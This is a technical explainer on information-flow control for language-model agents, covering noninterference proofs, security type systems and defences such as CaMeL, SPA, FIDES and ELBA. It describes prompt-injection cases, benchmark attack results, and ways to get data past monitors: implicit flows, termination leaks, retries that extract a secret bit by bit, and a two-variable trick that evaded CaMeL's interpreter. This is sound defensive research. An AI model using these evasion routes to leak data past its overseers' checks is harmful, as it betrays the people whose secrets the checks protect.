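An explicit flow copies data or computes with it, such as when an agent puts the customer's balance into an email to Dov. An implicit flow reveals data through what the agent does or does not do, such as when it sends Dov a price list only if the account is in good standing.

Language models blur the distinction between explicit and implicit flows. A model that reads the balance and writes "a substantial amount" has neither copied the number nor taken a visible branch. Costa and colleagues handle this by giving the model's whole response the combined label of everything in its context, so the phrase counts as data derived from the record. The remaining implicit flow is mainly the pattern of calls, including calls that never happen.

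Blocking implicit flows severely limits what an agent can do. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference for secrets would essentially mean forbidding any tool call with public effects after any tool call that may read a secret. Ana's agent, for example, could not search the public web for an exchange rate after opening the customer record. Costa and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which they note also underlies TaintDroid, a tool that tracks private data on Android phones.

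Explicit secrecy holds the path fixed and varies only the stored data. For a complete or partial run that starts from stored data d₁, the effects of the tool calls are combined, in order, into a single function g from one state of the stored data to another. Explicit secrecy requires that if any other data d₂ has the same public entries as d₁, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public entries.

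Suppose Dov's inbox counts as public and a tool call copies the balance from the database into it. The function g puts 400 in the inbox when applied to d₁ and 900 when applied to d₂, so the run violates explicit secrecy. Now suppose the agent sent the price list because the account in d₁ was in good standing. This run passes because g sends the same price list whatever the account looks like. The real agent would have sent nothing if it had started from d₂, but checking explicit secrecy only involves repeating the first run's calls on d₂, not rerunning the agent.

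The proof assumes a deterministic model, and the definition leaves out side channels such as the timing of calls or the length of network packets. Explicit secrecy is reasonable protection against an attacker who wants the agent to send the record itself. It is much weaker when the secret is a single yes or no, because one visible choice by the agent can reveal it.

The original FIDES paper proves explicit secrecy, a confidentiality property. In the September 2025 revision, Costa and colleagues keep explicit secrecy for confidentiality and claim noninterference for integrity. The verdict rules may explain why the two guarantees differ. The trust rule checks the label of the request as well as the arguments, so it covers the choice of a consequential call, while the reader rule checks only the arguments. Garby and colleagues point out that the noninterference theorem covers only one agent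 loop. The builder can change the tools, but not the order in which the loop queries the model and acts on its responses.

### Runs that do not finish

A monitor that stops the agent when it denies a call creates another observable difference. Suppose the agent should send Dov a standard acknowledgement at the end of every task, but a customer record showing a dispute leads it to attempt a forbidden call first. Because the monitor stops the agent at that call, Dov receives the acknowledgement only if the record shows no dispute.

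Termination-insensitive noninterference allows hidden data to affect whether a run finishes, but not what the observer sees from a finished run. It requires the outputs of two runs to agree at n only when their inputs agree at n and both runs finish. A run can fail to finish because it loops forever or, in LLMbda, because a failed label check leaves it stuck. Garby and colleagues describe termination-insensitive noninterference as the standard guarantee, both for tools that check programs in advance and for monitors that track labels during a run.

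A single run of this kind leaks at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. One bit reveals very little of a long document, but it is enough to reveal whether a customer is bankrupt. The limit applies to each run separately, so a loop that retries failed runs outside the monitor's control can extract a secret bit by bit.

Agents raise a further problem because they act before they finish. The definition compares only final results, so it doesn't cover a run that emails Dov halfway through and then gets stuck. To rely on the guarantee, a builder can queue outgoing messages and send them only when the run has finished. This doesn't suit every tool, since the agent may need the reply to one message before it can write the next.

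### Models that sample

Comparing two outputs directly works only for deterministic programs. A language model usually samples its response, picking each token at random according to computed probabilities, so two runs of Ana's agent on the same data may produce different emails. The definition must therefore compare distributions, meaning the probabilities of everything the observer might see.

When every run finishes, noninterference means that if two inputs agree at n, every outcome the observer can distinguish is equally likely under both. When some runs don't finish, the probabilities of the finished outcomes form a subdistribution, which means they add up to less than one. The missing probability is the chance of not finishing. Requiring the two subdistributions to be equal would be too strict, because it would also require equal chances of not finishing.

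Garby and colleagues tried a repair that compares only the finished runs and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, but found it incorrect. Suppose the model chooses between two wordings, "thanks" and "noted", with equal probability. With one customer record, every run finishes. With another, the program gets stuck whenever the model has chosen "thanks". Among finished runs, the chance of "noted" is 50% with the first record and 100% with the second. The rescaled distributions differ even though the secret has affected only which runs finish, which the weaker guarantee permits.

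Garby and colleagues instead require the two subdistributions to be compatible. Subdistributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third subdistribution ω, with a total of at most one, that gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q

Here an outcome q is the set of all results that look the same to the observer. Because ω dominates both subdistributions, they could become equal if more of their runs finished. In the example, ω equals the first subdistribution, which gives 50% to each wording. It dominates the second, which gives 0% to "thanks" and 50% to "noted".

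The definition is restrictive because it limits the total of ω. A builder can test compatibility by taking the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome and adding the results. If the sum is more than one, no ω exists. An agent that writes "thanks" 90% of the time with one record and "noted" 90% of the time with another fails the test, because the sum is at least 180%.

Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires any two inputs that agree at n to produce compatible subdistributions for an observer at n. If the model is deterministic, this is the ordinary termination-insensitive property. If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical.

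The definition also limits how much the observer can learn from runs that fail to finish. Let a and b be the probabilities of not finishing under the two inputs. Garby and colleagues measure the difference between μ and ν as half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all outcomes, and prove that it is at most (a + b)/2. The proof uses ω as a bridge. Since both μ(q) and ν(q) lie at or below ω(q), the gap between them is no more than the two gaps up to ω(q) added together:

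|μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (ω(q) − μ(q)) + (ω(q) − ν(q))

Over all outcomes, ω sums to at most 1, μ to 1 − a, and ν to 1 − b. The right-hand side therefore sums to at most a + b, and halving this gives the bound.

If runs fail to finish 2% of the time with one record and 4% with another, the difference is at most (2% + 4%)/2 = 3%. The following invented figures reach that limit.

| What Dov sees | First record | Second record | Common bound ω |
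|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Thanks" | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| "Noted" | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| All finished runs | 98% | 96% | 100% |

The probabilities of the two wordings differ by 2 and 4 percentage points between the two inputs, and half the sum is 3. The bound applies to this combined measure, not to each outcome separately, so the gap for "noted" can be 4 points. No outcome's probability can differ by more than the larger of the two failure rates, because its probability under either input is at most its probability under ω. A company can therefore limit this leak by keeping its agent from getting stuck, whatever the data.

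Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program has this property at every level n, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it. They verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker. The proof constructs ω by running a modified version of the program, which replaces any computation with an empty placeholder as soon as its label becomes hidden from the observer. The modified version gives every visible outcome at least as much probability as the original does, because it never gets stuck in the parts it skips. It also behaves identically on two inputs that agree at n, because it never uses the parts that differ. Its subdistribution therefore dominates the original program's subdistributions on both inputs.

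The guarantee covers far more programs than a theorem about one agent loop, and it holds even if the model is nondeterministic or vulnerable to attack. It assumes that the probabilities of a response depend only on the conversation sent to the model. A model provider would break this assumption by adding a memory that carries facts between conversations. A customer's balance could then influence a later conversation that the monitor still labels public.

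## Checking a program or plan before it runs

Noninterference is defined over pairs of runs, but a checker can sometimes establish it by reading the program once, before any run. A security type system does this by checking labels the way a compiler checks ordinary data types. A compiler rejects, for example, a program that adds a number to a date, whatever their values.

Denning described such a check in the 1970s but argued only informally that it worked. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) turned her conditions into typing rules and proved that every program that follows them satisfies noninterference.

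### The typing rules

Each variable x has a fixed label, written Γ(x). As it reads the program, the checker also keeps a program-counter label, pc, which covers the data that decided whether the current line runs. It starts at the bottom of the lattice. There are four rules:

- A constant has the bottom label, a variable x has the label Γ(x), and a compound expression such as a + b has the join of the labels of its parts.
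- An assignment x := e, where e has label ℓ, passes if ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(x).
- A sequence of commands passes if each command passes with the same pc.
- A conditional or loop whose condition has label ℓ passes if everything inside it passes with pc ⊔ ℓ.

In the assignment rule, ℓ blocks explicit flows and pc blocks implicit ones. When a conditional or loop ends, the checker restores the earlier pc.

Stephen Chong of Harvard University, who teaches the rules in this form, describes pc as both an upper bound on the information that affects whether a command runs and a lower bound on the command's side effects. Volpano and colleagues used only the lower bound. They gave a command the type "τ cmd" if it assigns only to variables at label τ or higher, which is equivalent to the command passing with pc = τ.

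### Two short programs

Suppose Dov will see the final value of `outbox`, so its label is public, while only staff will see `memo`, so its label is secret. The customer's `balance` is secret and `price` is public. This program passes:

```
1  outbox := price
2  memo := price
3  if balance > 500 then
4      memo := balance
```

The check starts with pc = public. Line 1 passes because public ⊔ public ⊑ public. Line 2 moves public data into a secret variable, which the order allows. The condition in line 3 reads `balance`, so pc rises to secret for line 4. Line 4 passes because secret ⊔ secret ⊑ secret.

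The checker rejects this program:

```
1  outbox := price
2  memo := balance
3  if memo > 500 then
4      outbox := 0
```

Line 1 passes as before, and line 2 copies a secret into a secret variable. The condition in line 3 reads `memo`, so pc rises to secret. Line 4 assigns a constant, which is public, but public ⊔ secret = secret, and secret data may not flow to `outbox`. Line 4 doesn't copy the balance, but if Dov received 0 instead of the price, he could infer that the balance was above 500.

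### Why a program that passes is safe

The proof needs two lemmas. The first, Simple Security, is that an expression with label ℓ contains only variables whose labels are at or below ℓ, because the expression's label is the join of the labels of its parts, and a join is an upper bound. The second, Confinement, is that a command that passes with a given pc assigns only to variables whose labels are at or above pc, because ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(x) implies pc ⊑ Γ(x), and conditionals and loops can only raise pc.

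The theorem is that if a program passes the check and two runs of it start from memories that look the same to an observer at level n, the final memories also look the same to that observer, provided both runs finish. Volpano and colleagues prove this by induction on the run, so each case can assume the result for shorter runs.

If the observer can see x in an assignment x := e, then e's label is at or below Γ(x), which is at or below n. By Simple Security, the observer can also see every variable in e. Those variables have the same values in both runs, so x gets the same value in both. If the observer cannot see x, the assignment changes nothing the observer can see.

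Suppose a conditional's condition has label ℓ. If ℓ ⊑ n, the condition has the same value in both runs, so both take the same branch, and the result for shorter runs applies. Otherwise, the runs may take different branches. But both branches passed the check with a pc at or above ℓ, so by Confinement they assign only to variables at or above ℓ. None of these variables is visible, because a visible variable's label is at or below n, which would put ℓ at or below n too. The memories therefore still agree at n.

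Loops work the same way. Both runs enter or leave the loop together if its condition is visible, and if the condition is hidden, neither run changes anything visible in the loop, however many iterations it makes. A loop with a hidden condition might never end, which is why the theorem covers only runs that finish. The theorem also does not account for running time. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that took twice as long on one machine when a secret was zero, only because of how the processor cached two arrays.

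Earlier proofs attached a tag to every value and showed that the check matched the tags. Volpano and colleagues objected that such a proof assumes the tags are right. Their theorem is about the ordinary values a program computes. It also covers integrity, because the proof holds for any ordering of labels, including trusted ⊑ untrusted.

They note that the theorem fails if the language has an operation that converts untrusted values to trusted ones. It also fails if programs can draw random numbers, because two runs that start from the same memory may then differ. A language model that samples its response draws random numbers, so a plan that calls one needs the probabilistic version of noninterference.

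### Harmless programs that fail

The checker also rejects many programs that leak nothing, because it compares labels without working out values. The command `outbox := balance - balance` always stores zero, but the expression has a secret label because it contains a secret variable. The checker also rejects a conditional on the balance that assigns 1 to `outbox` in both branches, although Dov would see 1 either way.

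Another harmless program stores the balance in `outbox` and overwrites it with the price on the next line. The rules reject this program because a variable keeps one label throughout. Hunt and Sands study flow-sensitive systems in *From Exponential to Polynomial-time Security Typing via Principal Types*. These systems let a variable's label change from line to line, so they can accept such a program.

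No refinement can remove every false alarm. Suppose a program performs a long computation on public data and then copies the balance to `outbox`. The program is secure in the theorem's sense if and only if the computation never finishes. A checker that accepted exactly the secure programs would therefore have to decide whether an arbitrary computation finishes, which no program can do.

### Plans as programs

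Smith observed that this kind of analysis had found little practical use despite much research. It may work better for agents than for conventional software, because agents' plans are short and a developer can instruct the model to write them in a restricted language.

In the usual agent loop, the model chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the last one, so there is no program to check in advance. But a developer can have the model write the whole plan from Ana's request before the agent opens Dov's email, so that Dov cannot add or reorder steps. The check covers both branches of every conditional, while a monitor covers only the branch that runs. Because the check happens before any data arrives, rejecting a plan reveals nothing about the customer record, whereas a monitor that stops a run halfway can reveal something about it.

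A checker can infer labels for the intermediate results in such a plan. Each typing rule gives an inequality between labels, and the checker can start the unknown labels at the bottom of the lattice and raise them by joins until the inequalities hold. Smith gives this as another reason to require a lattice, since inferring labels over an arbitrary partial order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

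Fixing the plan in advance is not enough by itself, because the data it uses can still come from an attacker. *SPA* gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. A plan to read the invoice and pay it can run exactly as written and still send the money to the attacker. To catch this, the checker has to track the account number from the invoice to the payment.

### Checking a plan made of six kinds of step

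In SPA, a planner model writes each plan as a list of steps in JSON. A step may refer to earlier results or contain fixed values, but it cannot do arithmetic or define functions, so its dependencies are visible in the text. SPA's rules take the form below when its integrity order is reversed so that trusted lies below untrusted. Here L is the join of pc and the labels of everything the step uses.

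| Step | What it does | Label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Loads a result from an earlier request | The result gets its stored label ⊔ pc |
| Tool | Calls a tool | L must be at or below the tool's input limit; the result gets L ⊔ the tool's output label |
| Quarantined model | Has a model without tools process data | The result gets L |
| Display | Shows items to the user | Each item's label ⊔ pc must be at or below the display limit |
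| Condition | Chooses between two branches | Both branches use pc ⊔ the label of the test |
| Loop | Repeats steps for each item in a collection | The body uses pc ⊔ the label of the collection |

The tool's output label accounts for properties of the result that its arguments do not show. For example, a search with a harmless query still returns untrusted text. Results created inside a branch or loop cannot be used after it ends, so the verifier never has to label a variable that only one branch has set. Fixed values in the plan take the label of the user's request, which is also the starting pc label.

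Ana's task becomes five steps: read the email, have a quarantined model extract the customer's name, look up the record, have a quarantined model write the summary, and send it to Ben. SPA gives each tool a single output label, and the mailbox holds confidential mail as well as Dov's, so everything read from it is labeled (untrusted, secret). The name, record and summary all take the same label. If the tool that sends email accepts only trusted input, the verifier rejects the whole plan before the agent opens the mailbox.

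Ben's address comes from Ana's request and is trusted, but this doesn't help because SPA joins the labels of all arguments before comparing them with the tool's limit. If the company raises the limit so the email tool accepts untrusted input, it also permits plans that take the recipient from Dov's email. Separate limits for each argument would avoid this problem, and *SPA* lists them as future work.

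SPA is less strict about display steps. If the user may not see an item, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker and shows the rest. In the published algorithms, the marker can reveal information about a hidden value when the display step is inside a branch that depends on that value, because the marker appears only if the branch runs. Rejecting such plans, or showing a marker whether or not the branch runs, would prevent this leak.

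SPA also keeps results for later requests. It stores each result's value, label and description separately. The description records what the result represents, its structure and which request produced it, and the planner writes its wording before any tool runs. When Ana makes another request, the planner sees only the descriptions. To reuse a result, it adds a retrieve step, which restores the original label. An untrusted invoice that the agent saved on Monday is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday. If payments require trusted input, the verifier rejects a plan to pay the account named in that invoice.

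The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace tasks with planted attacks, and a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Without label checks, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, and only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, so writing the plan first had already prevented most of them. All four successes occurred in one banking task, where text processed by the quarantined model led to three unauthorised transfers and a password change. Label checks stopped all four, but task completion fell to 29.0%, and the verifier rejected about 53% of plans.

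In a version that splits each task over several requests, label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The attack rate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the 0.2% includes two runs where the verifier had rejected the plan. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, the planner retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks on. *SPA* notes that the attack in these tests was not designed to exploit stored data, so the low attack rate is weak evidence about attacks that do.

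SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, because a malicious provider might plant instructions in them. SPA first queries a model separately to make up the tools that the user's request seems to need. The planner writes a plan using these invented tools, and another model query matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and completion on single requests dropped to 14.1% even without label checks.

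The planner gets one attempt and never learns why a plan failed, so it cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until the verifier accepts it. But a sound verifier accepts only safe plans, so retries are dangerous only if the check has gaps. Allowing retries could recover some tasks, though not those that inherently need an untrusted value in a protected call.

### Secrets in a typed container

A planner can still write in a general programming language. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes code in Scala 3 and the Scala compiler checks it. The system, TACIT, uses capabilities, which are values that code must hold before it can write to a file, contact a server or cause any other effect. An experimental feature of the compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that can use none is pure,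 meaning it can only compute a result.

Secret files reach the program inside a container called `Classified`. Code can transform the contents only by passing the container a pure function, and the result stays in a container. A function that tries to copy the contents to a file has the file capability in its type, so the compiler rejects it before it runs. This enforces a stricter form of Confinement, under which code that reads a secret cannot write anything. TACIT also bans type casts and similar features that would let code hide a capability from the compiler.

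In this design, the model that writes the code may be the attacker, which is a stronger threat than most agent systems assume. That model never receives the contents of a container. If it prints a container, the user's terminal shows the real text and the model receives a placeholder. To summarise a secret document, the code passes the container holding it to a separate trusted model, which returns the summary in another container.

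Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a project with secret files, in 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 with malicious requests from the user. With the container, neither model revealed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Most of these leaks came from malicious requests, 8 of which succeeded against MiniMax. Sonnet resisted every planted instruction even without the container. The container reduced usefulness only slightly, with Sonnet completing 99.2% of its tasks and MiniMax 90.0%.

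The high completion rates partly reflect TACIT's narrower goal. It prevents secrets from leaking, but does not stop untrusted text from influencing calls the agent is allowed to make. When Odersky and colleagues moved AgentDojo's tasks to TACIT, one attack succeeded. The types also don't cover running time, or what an outside program does once the agent starts it.

### Types before the run, labels during it

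*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types for a different purpose. Its system, ELBA, uses Haskell for both the developer's program and the model's code, because Haskell's types show what effects a piece of code may have. The developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and a list of permitted operations, and the surrounding program determines what type the answer must have. The model writes code to produce the answer, and ELBA runs that code only if it has the right type. Otherwise, ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again.

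If the answer must be an integer, the type checker rejects code that deletes a file before returning one, because file access would appear in the type. Types can also record provenance. In one test, the agent had to compile bibliographies, and the function that writes an entry accepted only the type `Trusted Bib`. The model's code could get a value of that type only by fetching it from a particular database. Over 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from a conventional agent with web search.

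For secrecy and integrity labels, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that checks them at run time. LIO keeps a current label, the join of the labels of everything the computation has read. Before each write, it checks that the current label may flow to the destination. If a program fetches a stranger's web page and then writes to a destination that requires trusted data, the type checker accepts the program, but LIO stops it at the write. Here, the type checker ensures that the model's code cannot bypass LIO by calling Haskell's ordinary file and network functions.

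LIO can also run part of a program separately, so that reading untrusted data there doesn't change the main program's label. The result comes back in a labelled container that the main program can pass on without opening. Ana's agent could have a subagent read Dov's email and write the summary, then pass the unopened container to a sending function that checks the label against the recipient. Unlike SPA's quarantined model, the subagent may call tools, as long as LIO permits each call.

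Zhou and colleagues prove that any property that the language guarantees for well-typed programs still holds when those programs call `agent`. The proof replaces each call with ordinary code that queries a model, checks the answer's type and runs it. Since the model's code may call `agent` again, the proof uses induction on the depth of nested calls. It does not assume that the model behaves well. But the theorem only preserves existing guarantees, so ELBA's protection against leaks depends on LIO and the labels on the tools.

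All four models in the evaluation resisted every attack in AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks even with the policies off, so the standard test could not show any benefit from the policies. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attempts per model succeeded with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring marked 29 runs across the experiment as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address. The policies reduced task completion from 67–76% to 40–48%.

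ELBA still completed more tasks than CaMeL, which writes a whole program before reading any data. With policies on and the benchmark's direct attacks present, ELBA completed 43 to 52 of 105 tasks, compared with 23 to 30 for CaMeL. The two systems used different policies, which may explain some of this gap. ELBA also took about three times as long, because it queries a model again as data arrives.

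### What a check in advance cannot know

CaMeL and SPA are at a disadvantage when the next step depends on the content of the data. If Ana asks her agent to do whatever Dov requests in an email, no planner can choose the right tools until the agent has read the email. SPA can prepare branches for expected requests, but the email's content then determines which branch runs. Everything in that branch has an untrusted pc, and the verifier rejects any call there that requires trusted input. ELBA can write new code after reading the email, but LIO then checks the labels during the run and may stop the agent with the task half done.

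Checking a plan in advance also depends on correct descriptions of the tools. Volpano and Smith's *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security* extended the noninterference theorem to programs with procedures. Chong's *Language-Based Security* (2024) explains that in some later type systems, a function's type includes a program-counter label that sets a lower bound on its side effects. A compiler can verify that bound by reading the function's code, but an agent's checker usually cannot read a remote tool's code, so it has to rely on the label someone assigned to the tool. If an exchange-rate service is labelled private but publishes its request log, a plan that sends it a customer's balance will pass every rule and still leak the balance.

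Zheng and Myers point out in *Dynamic Security Labels and Static Information Flow Control* that real systems have security policies that nobody can determine when analysing the program. For example, a customer record might contain its own list of authorised readers, so its label isn't known until the lookup. A checker that needs a fixed label before then has to assume the most restrictive one that any record could have, so it rejects a plan to send the summary to Ben even if he is allowed to read this customer's record. A monitor that reads the list when the record arrives can allow the call.

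## Tracking labels while the agent runs

A runtime monitor also doesn't need a finished plan, so it can protect the ordinary agent loop. Its weakness is that it tracks only the steps the agent actually takes.

### The agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues add one value to the agent loop, the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the conversation so far. If c stands for the context label, which starts at ⊥, their basic version runs as follows:

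```
 1  add the new message, with label ℓ, to the conversation
 2  c := c ⊔ ℓ
 3  query the model with the conversation; the reply gets label c
 4  if the reply is a plain answer: return it with label c
 5  if the reply requests tool f with arguments a₁ … aₖ:
 6      if the policy denies the call: stop
 7      run f
 8      r := c ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₖ ⊔ labels of all stored data f may read
 9      give label r to the result and to all stored data f may write
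10      return to line 1 with the result as the new message
```

Only line 2 changes the context label, and it uses a join, so the label can never fall during a session. In this version, the request and every argument come from the same reply, so the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₖ all equal c. Line 8 lists them separately because more refined versions let them differ.

The check in line 6 comes before the tool runs because the monitor cannot take back an email once it is sent. Costa and colleagues note that the loop could also record the labelled history and check rules about the whole sequence, such as a limit of one payment per session. They treat answers to the user as harmless and do not check them. If other people can see the user's screen, the monitor should also check line 4.

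Line 9 replaces the old labels of stored data, so the builder has to interpret what a tool "may read" broadly. A tool that appends a line to a file leaves the old text in place, so the file's old label must be among the inputs in line 8. Otherwise, appending a public line to a secret file would label the whole file public. The same applies to a tool that sometimes leaves the file unchanged.

### Ana's session, step by step

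Suppose the company lets its agents read and look things up freely, exempts mail between staff from the trust rule, and applies the reader rule to everything the agent sends. The session then goes like this:

| Step | New item | Its label | Context label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's instructions and Ana's request | (trusted, everyone) | (trusted, everyone) | |
| 2 | Request to read Dov's email | (trusted, everyone) | (trusted, everyone) | Allow |
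| 3 | Dov's email | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}) | |
| 4 | Request to look up the customer | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}) | Allow |
| 5 | Customer record | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | |
| 6 | Request to send the summary to Ben | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | Allow |
| 7 | Confirmation from the mail system | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | |
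| 8 | Answer to Ana | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | |

The record in step 5 is trusted in the database, but the lookup returns it with an untrusted label. Dov can change which record the agent fetches by naming a different customer in his email, even though he cannot change the record's contents. The result therefore inherits the request's untrusted label.

The order of the steps affects which messages the reader rule allows. If Ana also wants Dov to get an acknowledgement, the agent can send one between steps 3 and 5, while Dov is still among the readers of the conversation. After step 5, the rule blocks every message to him, even a "thank you", because the model has read the record by then. Only Ana and Ben may read the confirmation in step 7, even though it probably contains nothing more than "sent".

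### Why a model call mixes everything

Line 3 gives the reply the label of the whole conversation, even if the reply only repeats a sentence from one message. In a conventional program, the line `c := a + b` shows that `c` does not depend on `d`. A language model has no such line to inspect, because it computes each token of its reply from all the tokens before it. Any of those tokens may change the reply, including by making the model leave something out. For example, a summary may omit the usual friendly closing because the record mentions a lawsuit.

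The monitor therefore has to treat the model as an unknown function of its entire input, and the join of the input labels is the lowest label that is safe for every such function. Asking the model which messages it used does not help, because its answer also depends on the same input.

A program can lower the label on a model's reply by giving the model less to read. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which estimates which messages influenced a reply and then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The second reply can have a lower label because the model did not read the other messages, and it is about as useful as the first. But the program chose those messages after analysing all of them. If it tends to keep a customer's record only when the customer is in debt, the choice reveals something about the debt.

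### One label per session, message or variable

The loop above effectively keeps a single label for the whole session. This is easy to build correctly, but one message from outside leaves everything untrusted until the session ends.

When each message has its own label, the program can choose which messages to send to the model. A query that contains only Dov's email produces a reply that Dov may read, even if the session has already loaded the customer record. This is safe only if the decision to make the query did not depend on the record. In LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, `fork` runs part of a program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original, and `clear` empties the conversation. Ana's agent can fork, clear the copy and have the model read the email there, which leaves the label of the main conversation unchanged. The returned value still has the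 email's label.

The most fine-grained approach labels individual variables. The program stores a tool's result in memory and shows the model only the variable's name, so an argument can have a different label from the request that uses it. A trusted request can then send untrusted text to a trusted address, which a single label for the whole session would not allow.

Odersky and colleagues point out that variable labels also have a gap, because a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation, for example by being printed or summarised. A system that labels variables therefore still needs a label on every conversation.

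Labels also stay separate only while the program's operations keep the values separate. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent writes an email with a trusted subject and body to an address extracted from untrusted text. The sending function checks the subject and body, which both pass, and then adds the email to a queue. Adding it joins all the labels inside the email, so the stored subject and body become untrusted. This is safe, but running the same check one line later would have blocked a legitimate email.

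### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is a leading system that labels variables. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) summarizes its design. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model as if it were a function, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planner does not read.

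The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns either allow or deny, with a reason.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample three-line plan. The first line reads the messages in a chat channel, the second has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and the third sends a message about a meeting to that address. Someone who posts in the channel cannot add a line to the plan, but a false address in a post can still redirect the message, like the false account number in SPA's invoice. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the call.

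A policy of this kind evaluates a single call using the information the interpreter has at that moment. It cannot enforce a rule about the future, such as one requiring an agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, checks the plan against such rules before the run, while CaMeL enforces rules about actual values and readers.

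CaMeL also addresses some implicit flows. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), the original CaMeL paper analyses leaks through conditional requests to outside servers and through exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) that change what the agent does next. In CaMeL's strict mode, the interpreter applies a condition's label to the code that the condition controls, as a program-counter label does. If a plan emails Dov only when the balance is above 500 euros, the interpreter blocks the email regardless of its content.

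### The branch not taken

A program-counter label taints the assignments that a program makes inside a branch. It does nothing about the assignments that the program would have made if the branch had run. J. S. Fenton described the resulting leak in 1974, and Denning later wrote it as a conventional program:

```
1  y := true
2  z := true
3  if secret then y := false
4  if y then z := false
```

Suppose `secret` is the only secret value at the start. A monitor that raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it produces these two runs:

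| After line | Run with secret = true | Run with secret = false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | y = true (public), z = true (public) | y = true (public), z = true (public) |
| 3 | y = false (secret), z = true (public) | y = true (public), z = true (public) |
| 4 | y = false (secret), z = true (public) | y = true (public), z = false (public) |

In both runs, `z` ends up equal to the secret and labelled public, even though the monitor labels every assignment correctly. In the first run, line 3 makes `y` secret, so line 4 has a secret condition, but the program skips the assignment to `z` and the monitor has nothing to relabel. In the second run, the program skips the assignment in line 3, so `y` stays public although its value reveals the secret. The monitor therefore treats the condition in line 4 as public.

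Garby and colleagues found this leak in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter blocks an email sent directly inside a branch on the account balance, but allows it if the program first copies the outcome of the test through two variables, as above, and then branches on the second.

The first half of this program is common in ordinary code, though nobody would write the whole program by accident. The earlier example, in which the agent overwrites a public file only if there is a dispute, leaks in the same way, even though no attacker influenced the plan.

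A type checker catches the leak in Fenton's example. The assignment in line 3 forces `y` to be secret, the condition in line 4 then forces `z` to be secret, and the checker rejects any later attempt to publish `z`.

A monitor that sees only the current run needs a different remedy. Austin and Flanagan, who studied the problem in 2009, let an assignment to a variable x go ahead only if

pc ⊑ the current label of x

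where pc is the program-counter label. Otherwise, the run stops. This is the no-high-upgrade rule that LLMbda applies to conversations, also called no-sensitive-upgrade. When the secret is true, line 3 tries to write to a public variable inside a secret branch, and the run stops there. When the secret is false, the run finishes with `z` equal to false. An observer who sees only finished runs always sees the same value. The secret now affects only whether the run finishes, which the termination-insensitive guarantee permits.

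The rule also stops harmless runs. Suppose a plan creates an empty public `note`, writes "large account" in it if the balance is above 500 euros, and shows the note only to Ana. Nothing would leak, but the run stops at the write. This happens only for customers with large accounts, so the fault is hard to reproduce. The programmer can prevent it by labelling the empty note as secret before the branch. The label is then the same whether or not the plan takes the branch, and the rule allows the write.

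An interpreter could do this automatically. Before it runs a branch with a secret condition, it can list every variable that either side might assign and raise all their labels, so the labels don't depend on which side runs. FIDES already does something similar for tools, since line 9 of the loop relabels everything a tool may write, whether or not the tool writes it on that call. This approach would suit CaMeL because its interpreter has the full text of a plan before running it. It doesn't suit a program that gets new code from a model in the middle of a branch, because the interpreter can't list the variables in code that doesn't exist yet. LLMbda allows such programs, so it stops the run instead.

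### Retries outside the monitor

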